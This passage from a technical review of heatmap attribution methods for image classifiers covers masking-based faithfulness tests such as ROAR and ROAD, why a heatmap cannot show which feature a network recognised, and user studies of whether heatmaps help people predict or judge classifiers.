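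In real photographs, the shape of the removed region matters. Song and colleagues removed half of each bird photograph at random and retrained the network. Its accuracy was 71 percent when they removed scattered pixels and 28 percent when they removed a single rectangle. Neighbouring pixels are similar, so a network can largely fill in scattered gaps, but a rectangle may take away the bird's entire head. This likely explains the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Across the methods, pixel-to-pixel variation in the removal masks accounted for 82 to 95 percent of the variation in accuracy, depending on the images and the removal rate.

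Blurring had no consistent effect on Grad-CAM, whose maps are already smooth. Grad-CAM's good ROAR results may therefore be partly due to its coarse grid. Song and colleagues recommend reporting pixel-to-pixel variation alongside the ROAR score.

### ROAD and the shape of the mask

The shape of a removed region can also reveal the class. If a map follows the outline of a horse, blanking out the hot pixels leaves a horse-shaped hole. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reports that a ResNet-18 trained only on the black-and-white masks from CIFAR-10 heatmaps reached almost 80 percent accuracy, compared with 85 percent on the full images. ROAR can therefore give a map a worse score for outlining the object well, because the retrained network can infer the class from the shape of the hole.

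Their alternative, ROAD (remove and debias), hides the hole. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

$$x_{i,j}=\tfrac{1}{6}\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours})+\tfrac{1}{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours})$$

If some neighbours are missing too, the software solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't recognise the filled-in pixels by their smoothness.

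The new fill made the rankings of eight methods much more consistent. A test can remove the hottest pixels first, which should hurt accuracy, or the coolest first, which shouldn't. With a fixed fill colour and retraining, the two orders gave unrelated rankings, with a correlation of −0.01, but with the new fill the correlation was 0.61. Rankings with and without retraining also agreed closely, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders. ROAD therefore skips retraining and evaluates one method in 33 seconds, compared with about 65 minutes for ROAR.

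The choice of fill also changed how the methods ranked. Among four versions of Integrated Gradients, the one with SmoothGrad was the worst at picking important pixels to remove when the fill was a fixed colour, and the best with the new fill. The squared and variance versions, which had done very well in ROAR's ImageNet tests, now ranked below plain Integrated Gradients. For Guided Backpropagation, however, those two versions were still among the best when the highest-scoring pixels were removed first.

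ROAD doesn't solve the blurring problem. Song and colleagues found that blurring improved ROAD scores in 78 of 81 comparisons. Researchers still use ROAD, often alongside location scores. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports ROAD, the pointing game and overlap with boxes for three classifiers, and treats their agreement as evidence of faithfulness. The location scores add little evidence of faithfulness, for the reasons above. On one part of ROAD, the new method and its closest rival differ by 0.001 to 0.003 on two of the classifiers, while results vary by up to 0.003 between random runs.

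### Heatmaps and radiologists on chest X-rays

Saporta and colleagues (2022) compared seven heatmap methods, including Grad-CAM, with radiologists on ten common findings in chest X-rays. Two radiologists outlined each finding to provide the reference, and three others marked the same images to show how well people agree with it. Human agreement is a fairer standard than a perfect match because radiologists draw somewhat different outlines. Ridley reported in *Solving the 'black box'*, for the radiology news site AuntMinnie, that all seven methods consistently did worse than the radiologists. Saporta and colleagues concluded that heatmaps weren't yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions.

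Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, and its gap to the radiologists was widest for small findings and those with complex shapes. The coarse grid probably explains part of this. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each cell of a 7 by 7 map covers 1,024 pixels, while a nodule measuring 16 by 16 pixels covers 256. Overlap scores usually divide the area two regions share by the area they cover together, so even a map that marks only the correct cell can't score above 25 percent.

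A poor match could also mean that the heatmap was unfaithful, or that it was faithful but the classifier relied on something other than the finding. The comparison can't distinguish between these causes, but any of them is a good reason for a doctor not to treat the highlighted region as an outline of the disease. Innani and colleagues recommend testing separately whether changing the region changes the prediction and whether the region makes sense to an expert, since a map can pass either test and fail the other.

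### What a good score supports

A good location score justifies using a method to find objects in similar images with a similar network, but not claiming that the network relied on those objects. A good masking score is better evidence for that claim, but only for the network, images and fill colour tested. It should be reported with the scores of a random map and a blurred copy of the same map. If the blurred copy scores better, the ranking may depend more on the shape of the maps than on what they reveal about the network. Masking scores have also failed to predict whether heatmaps help people, so they can't replace a test with users.

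An average score is a poor guide to any particular heatmap. Score-CAM's Average Drop of 31.5 percent includes zeros for the 30.6 percent of photographs in which confidence rose. In the remaining photographs, confidence fell by about 45 percent on average, even though the part the map marked as most important was still visible.

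## Why a heatmap does not say what the model recognised

Suppose a class activation map is perfectly faithful, so that each cell's value is exactly what that cell added to the target class's logit. The map then shows where the evidence is and how strong it is, but not which visual features the network found there, such as stripes, a colour or the shape of an ear.

Selvaraju and colleagues found it "unclear from the coarse heatmap why the network predicts" the label "tiger cat", and they attributed this to the coarse grid. A finer grid would solve part of the problem, because an ear and a striped flank would no longer share a cell. But a stripe's colour, width and direction all occupy the same pixels, so no increase in resolution can separate them.

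### What the sum over channels discards

A CAM from VGG-16's last convolutional layer reduces 100,352 activations to 196 numbers. In each cell, one weighted sum replaces 512 activations, which record how strongly the network detected each channel's pattern at that position.

Many sets of activations give the same weighted sum. Suppose only two channels matter, one for stripes with a weight of 2 and one for pointed ears with a weight of 1. A cell gets a value of 6 if its stripe and ear activations are 3 and 0, 0 and 6, or 2 and 2. With 512 channels, a cell's activations can vary in 511 independent directions without changing its value.

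The number of channels somewhat overstates the loss, because many channels are inactive on any given photograph and others vary together. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, reduced the hundreds of channels in one layer of GoogLeNet to a small set of groups for each photograph. But even if six groups were enough to describe a cell, the map would still replace six numbers with one, and a reader couldn't tell which group had produced the heat.

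In a network that ends in average pooling and one linear layer, channel $k$ in cell $(i,j)$ adds $w^c_k A^k_{ij}/Z$ to the logit. These contributions can be put in a table with a row for each cell and a column for each channel. The row totals are the heatmap. The column totals are each channel's contribution to the logit, which Olah and colleagues call channel attribution. Channel attribution keeps the features but loses their positions. Olah and colleagues warn that both summaries lose a great deal.

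Even the two summaries together don't determine the table. In the following examples, the rows stand for a cat's head and its flank, and the columns for a stripe channel and an ear channel:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\2&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

Every row and column adds up to 2 in both tables. In the left table, the ear channel responded to the head and the stripe channel to the flank, as expected. In the right table, the ear channel responded to something on the flank. This is probably a mistake by the network, but a reader couldn't detect it from the heatmap or the list of channels.

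### Two classifiers with the same heatmap

Take two classifiers that both end in average pooling and one linear layer, so that Grad-CAM shows exactly how much each cell adds to the logit, up to a constant factor. Each has a single channel that counts towards "tiger cat", with a weight of 2. In the stripe classifier this channel detects stripes, and in the ear classifier it detects pointed ears. The photograph shows a striped cat's head from the front. Both channels respond to it, with the same feature map:

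$$A=\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The average activation is 1.5, so the logit is 3 in both classifiers. If the only other class, "other cat", has a fixed logit of 1, both give "tiger cat" a probability of 0.88. The two heatmaps are identical.

A second photograph shows a striped cat with folded ears in the same pose. The stripe classifier produces the same feature map as before and again gives "tiger cat" a probability of 0.88. In the ear classifier, the channel does not activate, so the logit is 0, the probability is 0.27, and the answer changes to "other cat". No one could have predicted this difference from the heatmaps for the first photograph. Covering the highlighted region wouldn't have helped either, because that would hide both the ears and the stripes, and both probabilities would drop to 0.27.

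Exactly equal feature maps are an artificial case, but similar ones are enough to mislead a reader. Similar maps are likely because each cell depends on a much wider area of the image than it covers, so a channel for forehead stripes and a channel for ears can easily peak in the same cell. Normalising then removes any constant factor between the two maps.

*TextCAM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison with trained classifiers, using computer-generated scenes containing red or blue cubes and balls. One frozen network supplied the features for two linear heads, one trained to tell cubes from balls and the other to tell red from blue. For a blue cube and a red ball, the two heads' Grad-CAM maps were nearly identical and centred on the object. The demonstration covers only two images, but others would probably give similar results, since an object's shape and colour occupy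 the same few cells.

In that experiment, the labels indicated which feature each head used, because a head that answers "blue" presumably uses colour. But labels can also mislead. Zhao and colleagues balanced the four combinations of shape and colour in their data. If every cube had been blue and every ball red, a classifier trained to answer "cube" or "ball" could have used colour alone and made no errors. Its heatmap would still cover the object, and anyone who saw it next to the label "cube" would probably conclude that the classifier had recognised the shape.

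### What else is missing

The ReLU in Grad-CAM removes evidence against the target class. Negating the gradient recovers some of this evidence, but only for features present in the photograph. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues point out in *What is Missing?* (2026) that a network can also use the absence of a feature. For example, it may be more confident that a dog is an Irish setter because it doesn't detect a Sussex spaniel's snout.

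Suppose the setter logit is twice the activation of a "red coat" channel minus three times the activation of a "spaniel snout" channel. On a photograph of a setter, these activations are 2 and 0, so the logit is 4. The snout channel is zero everywhere, so it adds nothing to any weighted sum of feature maps and can't appear in the heatmap. Yet an activation of 1 in that channel would lower the logit from 4 to 1.

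Hesse and colleagues also built a small network by hand in which one output is high when there is rightward motion but no leftward motion. Standard attribution maps did not show that the absence of leftward motion mattered. They propose making a map for the target class on images of other classes. A map for "Irish setter" on a photograph of a spaniel could show the snout as negative evidence, if the method keeps negative values. They caution that noise can also produce negative values, so such a map doesn't prove that the network uses the absence of a feature.

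A heatmap doesn't show how regions combine either. Of the two earlier score functions for a cat's ears, the first needs only one ear and the second needs both. When both ears are visible, Integrated Gradients gives each ear 0.5 under either function, so the maps are the same. Yet covering one ear leaves the first score at 1 and drops the second to 0.

Trained networks also have more than one way to reach an answer. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) describes photographs in which a small patch was enough for a network to recognise the object, yet removing that patch did not lower its confidence. It concludes that networks use several cues and that one heatmap may be insufficient. In *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020), Shitole, Li and colleagues searched systematically for alternative explanations and found several fairly compact ones for many images.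 A heatmap with three warm patches could therefore mean that the network needs all three or that any one is enough.

A heatmap also does not show what change to the image would alter the decision. The two cat classifiers in the example produce the same heatmap, but folding the cat's ears changes the ear classifier's answer, and dyeing its coat a plain colour changes the stripe classifier's answer. Finding out what would alter a decision requires changing the input and running the model again, as *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* recommends.

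Mapping the difference between the target class's logit and that of a particular alternative narrows down the location but still doesn't identify the feature. Finer-CAM highlighted the wings of a blue grosbeak in a comparison with a grandala, but the map doesn't show whether the network used the colour of the wings or something else, such as the pattern of the feathers. A birdwatcher who guessed colour would be relying on knowledge of how the birds differ.

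Finally, one map is weak evidence about other images. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) explains that individual heatmaps can't establish that a network consistently avoids a shortcut, because some images don't contain the shortcut. If a network recognises wolves by the snow when there is any, and by the animal's face otherwise, its map for a wolf on grass will look reasonable.

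### The husky and the flute

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that knowing where a network looks is not enough to know what it does with that part of the image. Rudin illustrates this with a photograph of a husky and two maps, showing the evidence for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute", that look essentially the same. Someone who saw only the husky map might find it convincing and not realise that the flute map is just as good. Rudin therefore criticises researchers for showing maps only for the correct class. If the maps for all classes are identical, they would look equally convincing for a model that is always wrong.

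The two maps in this example could match for two reasons. Rudin suggests that maps for different classes match because saliency methods tend to highlight edges. That would be a fault of particular methods, and Grad-CAM did produce different maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat". But both maps could also be faithful. The dog is the main object in the photograph, so any slight evidence for a flute probably lies on the dog too.

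Suppose the dog lies in a single cell that has an activation of 4 in a fur channel and 1 in a channel for long, straight edges. The weights for "husky" are 2 and 0, so the cell gets a value of 8. The weights for "flute" are 0 and 1, so the same cell gets a value of 1. Each map has one hot cell, so normalising makes the maps identical. They rest on different features, but even a more faithful heatmap method wouldn't show that difference.

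Rudin concludes that people should use inherently interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. The husky example shows only that one kind of explanation is incomplete, so this conclusion also depends on other arguments, including that any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong for some inputs.

### Pixels as the wrong unit

Olah and colleagues doubt that individual pixels are the right unit of explanation. A pixel's meaning depends heavily on the pixels around it, its value changes with brightness and contrast even when the object stays the same, and it is far removed from an idea such as "labrador retriever". They would rather ask whether a feature the network detected at a position, such as a floppy ear, contributed to the label.

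CAM methods come close to this because they start from a hidden layer, where channels respond to such features. But they then add up the channels and lay the result over the photograph, so the heatmap no longer shows which features contributed. The objection still applies to a CAM's larger cells, because each cell is a location.

This argument works best if each channel has a clear meaning. Olah and colleagues chose GoogLeNet because its channels seemed unusually meaningful, but even there they found some that respond to a mixture of things, such as cats and cars. Knowing that such a channel was active wouldn't tell us which of those things the network had detected. Olah and colleagues are still right about what heatmaps lose, but separating the channels might not be enough to recover it.

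Olah and colleagues want to keep the network and explain it through its internal features, while Rudin, who makes similar criticisms, wants to replace it where the stakes are high. The structure of the network affects how far the first approach can go. If only average pooling and one linear layer follow the channels, each channel's contribution to the logit can be calculated exactly. In VGG-16, three fully connected layers combine the channels in complicated ways, so even someone who knew what every channel detected might not know how the network used the information.

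### Recent statements of the problem

Researchers still describe the gap in similar terms. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) states that standard saliency maps show where a model attends but not what it perceives. Zhao and colleagues note that a map highlighting a bird's beak does not show whether the model used its shape, colour or texture. *CE-FAM* (Kuroki and Yamasaki, 2025) states that users have to interpret the highlighted regions themselves. According to *SketchXplain* (Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026), a user may know where to look without understanding why the region is relevant. Fel writes that people have to guess the feature, and that their guess may differ from what the model uses.

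All of these authors develop alternatives to ordinary heatmaps, so they have some incentive to emphasise the problem. But Nguyen and colleagues make the same point in a general overview, noting that a map doesn't show whether a network learned "bird beak" or "bright area".

*Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), written by the product's developers, describes a medical model that drafts radiology reports and can show a Grad-CAM-style heatmap for an answer. In some chest X-ray cases, the heatmap covered the correct region but the answer was wrong. The report compares this to an error of cognition, in which the model "looks in the right place but draws the wrong conclusion". A radiologist therefore can't assume that a well-placed heatmap confirms the answer.

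### When location is enough

Sometimes the location of the highlighted area is enough to reveal a fault in a classifier. Delzer and Bender trained a classifier to recognise smiles in portraits after adding a watermark to the bottom right corner of every image. The watermark was bolder in most of the smiling portraits. Heatmaps made with layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted the watermark, which made it obvious that the classifier was using something other than the mouth. The maps alone didn't show that the watermark's boldness mattered, rather than its presence, but the fault was clear without that information.

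People often want to know whether a network used the object or the background. A faithful heatmap is better at ruling out an explanation than at confirming one. For example, if a smile classifier's heatmap highlights only a watermark, the classifier didn't rely on the smile. But if it highlights only the mouth, the classifier could have used the curve of the lips, the visible teeth or the colour of lipstick.

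A set of maps can reveal more than a single map can. Suppose a photograph shows a cat stretched out, with its ears and striped tail at opposite ends. The stripe classifier's map would highlight the tail, and the ear classifier's map would highlight the head. Similar results on a few dozen photographs would suggest the rule each classifier follows, but only if the photographs separate the features. Someone who has photographs of striped cats with folded ears can also tell the two classifiers apart by their class scores, without heatmaps.

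Software can help to find patterns in large sets of maps. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) measures the similarity of two heatmaps $h_i$ and $h_j$, for example with

$$s_{ij}=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ sets how quickly the similarity falls as the maps diverge. It groups similar maps into clusters, which a person then inspects. Delzer and Bender applied it to handwritten digits, with half of the zeros coloured red and all the other digits white. The maps for the zeros formed two clusters, one for images the network classified by colour and one for images it classified by shape.

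This looks like an exception to the argument, because a digit's colour and shape occupy the same pixels. Differences between many maps can provide clues that no single map contains. But SpRAy can also use scores from a deeper layer, before the channels are summed, which Delzer and Bender say helps to separate features that overlap in the image. Those scores contain information that an ordinary heatmap doesn't. A person still has to work out what the images in each cluster have in common, and in Delzer and Bender's experiments SpRAy worked poorly on complex features and on groups with very few images.

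The information missing from a heatmap is available until the last step, when the weighted feature maps are added together. A program that computes a CAM already has every feature map and its weight, so it can list the channels that contributed most to the hottest cell. The list might show that channel 137 supplied most of the heat, but this is useful only if someone can find out what channel 137 detects. Methods for naming features address this problem.

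### What the argument predicts

If the argument is right, a faithful heatmap should help people tell which of two features a network used when the features are in different places, but not when they share a place. For a CAM, two features share a place if they are close enough to affect mostly the same cells, even if a person can easily see that they are separate.

Heatmaps could expose only some of the shortcuts that medical classifiers learn. Delzer and Bender mention a pneumonia classifier that relied on markers that differed between hospitals, and cancer classifiers that relied on how a particular laboratory stained its samples. A marker usually lies away from the lungs, so a heatmap could expose it. The stain colours the same tissue that contains the signs of cancer, so a heatmap highlighting that tissue would look right whether the classifier used the stain or the signs of cancer.

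| Two features the network might use | Positions | Should a heatmap help? |
|---|---|---|
| Smile or watermark | Mouth and corner | Yes |
| Wolf or snow | Animal and surroundings | Yes |
| Pneumonia or hospital marker | Lungs and usually the margin | Yes, if they are far enough apart |
| Signs of cancer or laboratory stain | Same tissue | No |
| Shape or colour of a cube | Same object | No |
| Stripes or ear shape, with the head seen from the front | Same few cells | No |

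Experiments can test this prediction by asking people to tell from a single heatmap whether a network relied on an object's shape or its colour. If people could do this reliably, the prediction would be wrong. The experiments must include networks that rely on the feature people wouldn't expect. Otherwise, participants could answer correctly by assuming that the network uses the same feature they would, even if the heatmap didn't help them.

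## What people can and cannot do with heatmaps

How much a heatmap helps depends on the task. In experiments, Grad-CAM maps made people much better at predicting the answers of a classifier that relied on the background of a photograph, but helped them much less to judge whether a particular answer was right.

### Finding a shortcut

A heatmap can help people find a shortcut that a classifier has learned, as the Grad-CAM paper shows with a classifier that tells doctors from nurses. Its heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles, which pointed to the gender imbalance in its training images. The classifier did well on held-out images from the same image search as its training images but worse on a gender-balanced test set, where it mistook several female doctors for nurses and male nurses for doctors. After the researchers rebalanced the training images, their example heatmaps highlighted a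 white coat, a stethoscope and a nurse's short sleeves instead.

The maps pointed to a real fault but didn't show how large it was. Labeling every man a doctor and every woman a nurse would be correct for 85.5 percent of the search results (78 percent of the doctors and 93 percent of the nurses) and 50 percent of the balanced test set. The classifier reached 82 percent on the test set, so it must have used a good deal besides gender.

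The case also doesn't show that a user would find a shortcut without suspecting one first. The people who read the maps had balanced the test set by gender, so they may already have suspected the problem. Comparing the error rates for men and women would have exposed it without a heatmap.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested people who didn't know what to look for. The researchers planted shortcuts in training images: a small text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a classifier as relying on a shortcut if adding the shortcut to images that lacked it switched the classifier's answer to the associated class more than 85 percent of the time. A normal classifier had to switch less than 10 percent of the time.

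They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to assess a classifier of dog breeds. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend it, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts and told the other group nothing. The median ratings were:

| Explanation | Normal, no warning | Shortcut, no warning | Normal, warning | Shortcut, warning |
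|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV, which measures reliance on a named concept | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Participants rated the faulty classifier 3 with SmoothGrad maps and 4 without any explanation, so the maps had some effect. But 3 is the middle of the scale, so participants who saw the maps were unsure about the classifier and did not reject it. Only participants who were warned and saw TCAV results rejected it.

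One reason may be that SmoothGrad highlights a tag whether or not the classifier uses it. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps of tagged images with an ideal map that marks only the tag. For dog breeds, the average similarity (SSIM) was 0.76 when the classifier relied on the tag and 0.73 when it didn't. SSIM is an imperfect measure, but these figures suggest that heat on the tag was very weak evidence of a shortcut. None of the heatmap methods they tested reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there.

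Adebayo and colleagues recommend that anyone who suspects a visible shortcut make heatmaps of images that contain it, with the class associated with the shortcut as the target. It seems better to add the suspected shortcut to other images and check whether the classifier's prediction changes, since the researchers relied on that test to establish which classifiers were faulty.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It proposes a way to score how well any kind of explanation can reveal an unknown shortcut, and argues that some kinds may be effective. But such a score doesn't measure whether people can use the explanation. Two sets of maps can differ measurably without anyone noticing the difference or knowing what it means.

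### Photograph or caption?

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), the paper that introduced TCAV, reports an experiment in which people judged whether a network relied on the pictured object or on a caption. The researchers trained networks to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers in photographs with a caption at the bottom. In one training set the caption always named the right class, and in another it was always a random word. They found out which feature each network had used by testing it on photographs without captions.

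Fifty people looked at Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad maps, four images at a time, and rated how important the photograph and the caption were to the network. They were right 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They were very confident in wrong answers about as often as in right ones. For cabs, the network relied mainly on the photograph even when every training caption was correct, but people thought the caption mattered more.

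This result seems to conflict with the prediction that a heatmap should help when two features are in different places, because the caption had its own strip at the bottom. But the prediction only covers faithful maps, and pixel-gradient maps may highlight the sharp edges of letters regardless of what the network uses, as they did with the tag. The choice of method also affected what people concluded about the same network. Whenever one kind of map led them to the right answer, the other kind did not. Neither this experiment nor the one with dog breeds included a CAM method.

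### Naming the target class

It should be easier to tell which class a heatmap explains than what the network used. Selvaraju and colleagues tested whether people could identify the class, using 43 online workers and photographs that each contained exactly two kinds of object. The workers saw only the finished visualisation, not the photograph, and chose between the two classes. They gave about 810 answers for each method.

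Guessing between two options would be right 50 percent of the time, so the 61 percent for Guided Grad-CAM was only 11 points above chance, and the 44 percent for Guided Backpropagation was below it. The experiment didn't include plain Grad-CAM maps. Guided Grad-CAM shows the detail of whatever is in the highlighted region, so a worker could succeed just by recognising the object.

Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (*Disentangling Hallucinations*, 2026) ran a similar test with 200 people from 21 countries. Their maps came from newer models that connect images with text, such as CLIP, so the target was a word instead of one of a fixed set of classes. They chose 50 photographs, each with at least two kinds of object, and made maps for three words per photograph. Participants could choose either of two objects in the photograph or "none of them".

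The third option matters because these maps often highlight something even if the target is absent. In a photograph of a horse and a dog, for example, a map for "sheep" may mark the animals. Bilgiç and colleagues explain this with the lists of numbers, or vectors, that a model uses to represent words. Vectors for related words point partly in the same direction. If each vector has length 1 and $\theta$ is the angle between "sheep" and "dog", then

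$$t_{\text{sheep}} = \cos\theta\; t_{\text{dog}} + r$$

where $r$ is the part of "sheep" that has nothing in common with "dog". Many heatmap methods are at least approximately linear in the word's vector, which means that the maps add up in the same way:

$$V_{\text{sheep}} \approx \cos\theta\; V_{\text{dog}} + V_r$$

$\cos\theta$ averaged 0.59 across all pairs of the 1,000 ImageNet class names. If the second term is small, a "sheep" map with this overlap is a copy of the "dog" map at 59 percent strength, and normalising restores it to full strength. Subtracting the parts that a word shares with related words before making the map fixes this.

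The remedy made participants more accurate and more confident, but the choice of heatmap method mattered even more. Converting the reported test statistics into shares of variance suggests that the method accounted for about 15 percent of the variation in accuracy and the remedy for about 7 percent, in each case excluding variation due to the other factor.

In either experiment, a person could name every target correctly without knowing what the model recognised, because the researchers chose the targets and finding the right object was enough to answer.

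### Predicting the classifier

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin, Fel and colleagues used a more demanding test, reasoning that someone who understands a classifier's rule should be able to predict its answers on new images, including its mistakes. They recruited 1,150 people online, and their three main analyses cover the 723 who passed the screening.

In each of three sessions, participants studied five images with the classifier's answers and, in most groups, a heatmap for each image. They then predicted the classifier's answers for seven new images without heatmaps. Showing heatmaps at this stage could have given away the answers without teaching participants the classifier's rule. One comparison group never saw a heatmap, and another saw maps from a program that marks eye-catching regions without using the classifier.

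The score for a heatmap method is a ratio:

$$\text{Utility-}K=\frac{a_K}{a_0}$$

Here $a_K$ is the accuracy of people who studied $K$ images with heatmaps, and $a_0$ is the accuracy of people who studied the same images without them. The overall Utility combines the three sessions. A value of 1 means no gain, and a value below 1 means that people did worse with the heatmaps.

There were three pairs of classes:

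- **Husky or wolf.** The classifier relied on the background, such as snow or grass. It was wrong on half of the images shown, so knowing the animals didn't help.
- **Two plant families.** The leaves had similar shapes, and the useful features were details such as veins and edges. The participants were not botanists.
- **Kit fox or red fox.** A ResNet-50 often confused these two species, and again half of the answers shown were wrong.

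The table gives the Utility scores, with an asterisk where the improvement over no heatmap was statistically significant:

| Maps | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
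| Maps that ignore the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

People correctly predicted 82 percent of the husky-or-wolf classifier's answers with Grad-CAM heatmaps and 62 percent without heatmaps. This is the best evidence that ordinary users can learn from heatmaps that a classifier relies on a shortcut. The shortcut here was the background, which is separate from the animal, so even a coarse map can distinguish the two.

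Utility scores for different tasks aren't directly comparable, because people who already do well without a heatmap have less room to improve. On the leaves, people predicted 75 percent of the answers without one, so the highest possible Utility was 1.33. With Grad-CAM, people closed about 54 percent of the gap to perfect accuracy for huskies and wolves, and about 30 percent for leaves. The difference between the two tasks is still large, but smaller than it looks from the Utility scores.

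The rankings also changed, with plain gradients tied for last among the real heatmap methods on huskies and wolves but tied for first on leaves. Their fine detail may be more useful for leaf veins than for a snowy background, but the methods differed too little on leaves to support much of a conclusion.

No method helped on the fox images. People correctly predicted 54 percent of the answers with Grad-CAM and 60 percent without heatmaps, and the differences between the groups were not significant overall.

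### Why the maps failed on foxes

Colin and colleagues found that neither unfaithfulness nor excessive complexity explained well why the fox maps failed. Methods with good deletion scores were, if anything, slightly less useful to people. Simpler maps, as estimated by how well they compressed as JPEG files, were more useful for huskies and wolves, but complexity didn't explain the failure on foxes.

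A third explanation worked better, namely that maps were less useful when the regions they highlighted in the two classes looked more alike. For each method, the researchers cut out these regions and compared them using LPIPS, a computer measure designed to approximate human judgments of similarity. On the foxes, all six methods highlighted regions that looked very similar. This is what one would expect if people need to know what the classifier recognised and the map shows only where it was.

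The finding is a correlation across 18 combinations of method and task, but these cover only three tasks, so it rests on less data than it seems to. The fox task also differed from the husky and wolf task in other ways, including the network and the source of its mistakes. In the husky task, the network learned a simple rule from a deliberately biased training set. A ResNet-50 may not follow any rule about foxes that a person could learn from 15 images, with or without an explanation.

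Fel, who worked on the study, raises a similar possibility in a later thesis. Heatmaps may reveal too little, but Fel also considers whether the models need to reason more like people. The results fit both explanations, and both could be true.

### Judging a single answer

A user often sees one image, one answer and one heatmap, and has to decide whether to accept the answer. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, tested 320 lay people on this task. Each person saw images with a ResNet-34's top answer and its confidence, and said whether the answer was right. Some groups also saw a heatmap or the three most similar training images from the predicted class. The average accuracy was:

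| Shown with the answer and confidence | Everyday objects and animals (ImageNet) | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation, a masking method | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap that ignores the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Adding Grad-CAM to the confidence score barely helped people. It also helped no more than the heatmap from a program that ignores the classifier and marks the main object in any photograph. On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with the masking method and with the similar images.

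The test was difficult by design. A third of the classifier's answers were correct, a third were ordinary mistakes, and a third were mistakes deliberately caused by slightly altering the image. Someone who always said "wrong" would therefore have been right about 67 percent of the time. Every group did worse than that on dog breeds, so people must have accepted many wrong answers.

Heatmaps did better when the researchers left out the altered images and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs in ImageNet. A program that accepted every answer with a confidence of at least 0.55 made the right decision 80.8 percent of the time. People who saw only the answer and confidence reached 84.8 percent, and those with heatmaps reached up to 88.8 percent. But people also beat the program when they used the heatmap that ignores the classifier, so some of the benefit may come from drawing attention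 to the main object. On dog breeds, people with or without heatmaps did worse than the program's 81.1 percent, probably because they didn't know enough about the breeds to correct the classifier.

Nguyen and colleagues also found that location scores, including the pointing game, poorly predicted how well people did with a map. Together with Colin and colleagues' deletion results, this means that neither of the two usual kinds of score can replace a test with users. In a smaller study, 11 AI experts did significantly better with similar training images than with Grad-CAM, so knowing how the method works may not be enough to make its maps useful.

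*HIVE* (2021) tested Grad-CAM and three networks with built-in explanations on nearly 1,000 people. Participants found 60 percent of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. When they had to pick the correct prediction from four, each with its own explanation, they were right about 40 percent of the time. That is better than the 25 percent expected from guessing, but too low for people to rely on the explanations to catch mistakes.

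A well-placed heatmap probably makes a wrong answer more believable because it draws attention to whatever supports that answer. If a classifier calls a kit fox a red fox, the map for "red fox" usually marks the fox, which looks sensible.

### Trusting a map because it looks good

People may also judge a classifier by how neat its heatmaps look. Selvaraju and colleagues showed 54 online workers maps from two networks, VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet, for images that both had classified correctly. The workers rated which network seemed more reliable, on a scale where +2 meant VGG-16 was clearly better. The average rating with Guided Grad-CAM was 1.27, so the workers tended to favour the more accurate network without seeing either make a mistake.

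However, the average was already 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation, whose maps can look almost the same after someone scrambles a network's weights. Workers may have preferred VGG-16 because its maps were cleaner, and it also happened to be the more accurate network.

Bhusal and colleagues found that people tended to trust classifications more when shown cleaner maps, even though those maps came from less accurate networks. They showed gradient maps to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision, who rated their trust in the classification from 1 to 5. Ratings averaged 2.02 with maps from ordinary networks, 3.08 with maps from adversarially trained networks, and 3.14 with maps from a version that also smoothed its feature maps. The ordinary networks were about 10 percentage points more accurate on normal test images.

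Adversarially trained networks are much better at classifying deliberately altered images, so the students' trust would be reasonable in some settings. But the students could not have learned this from the maps. Many described the ordinary maps as too noisy, and they seem to have taken the noise as a sign that the network was unreliable. Ratings of trust or satisfaction are therefore poor evidence that a heatmap has helped anyone understand a model.

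### Clinicians

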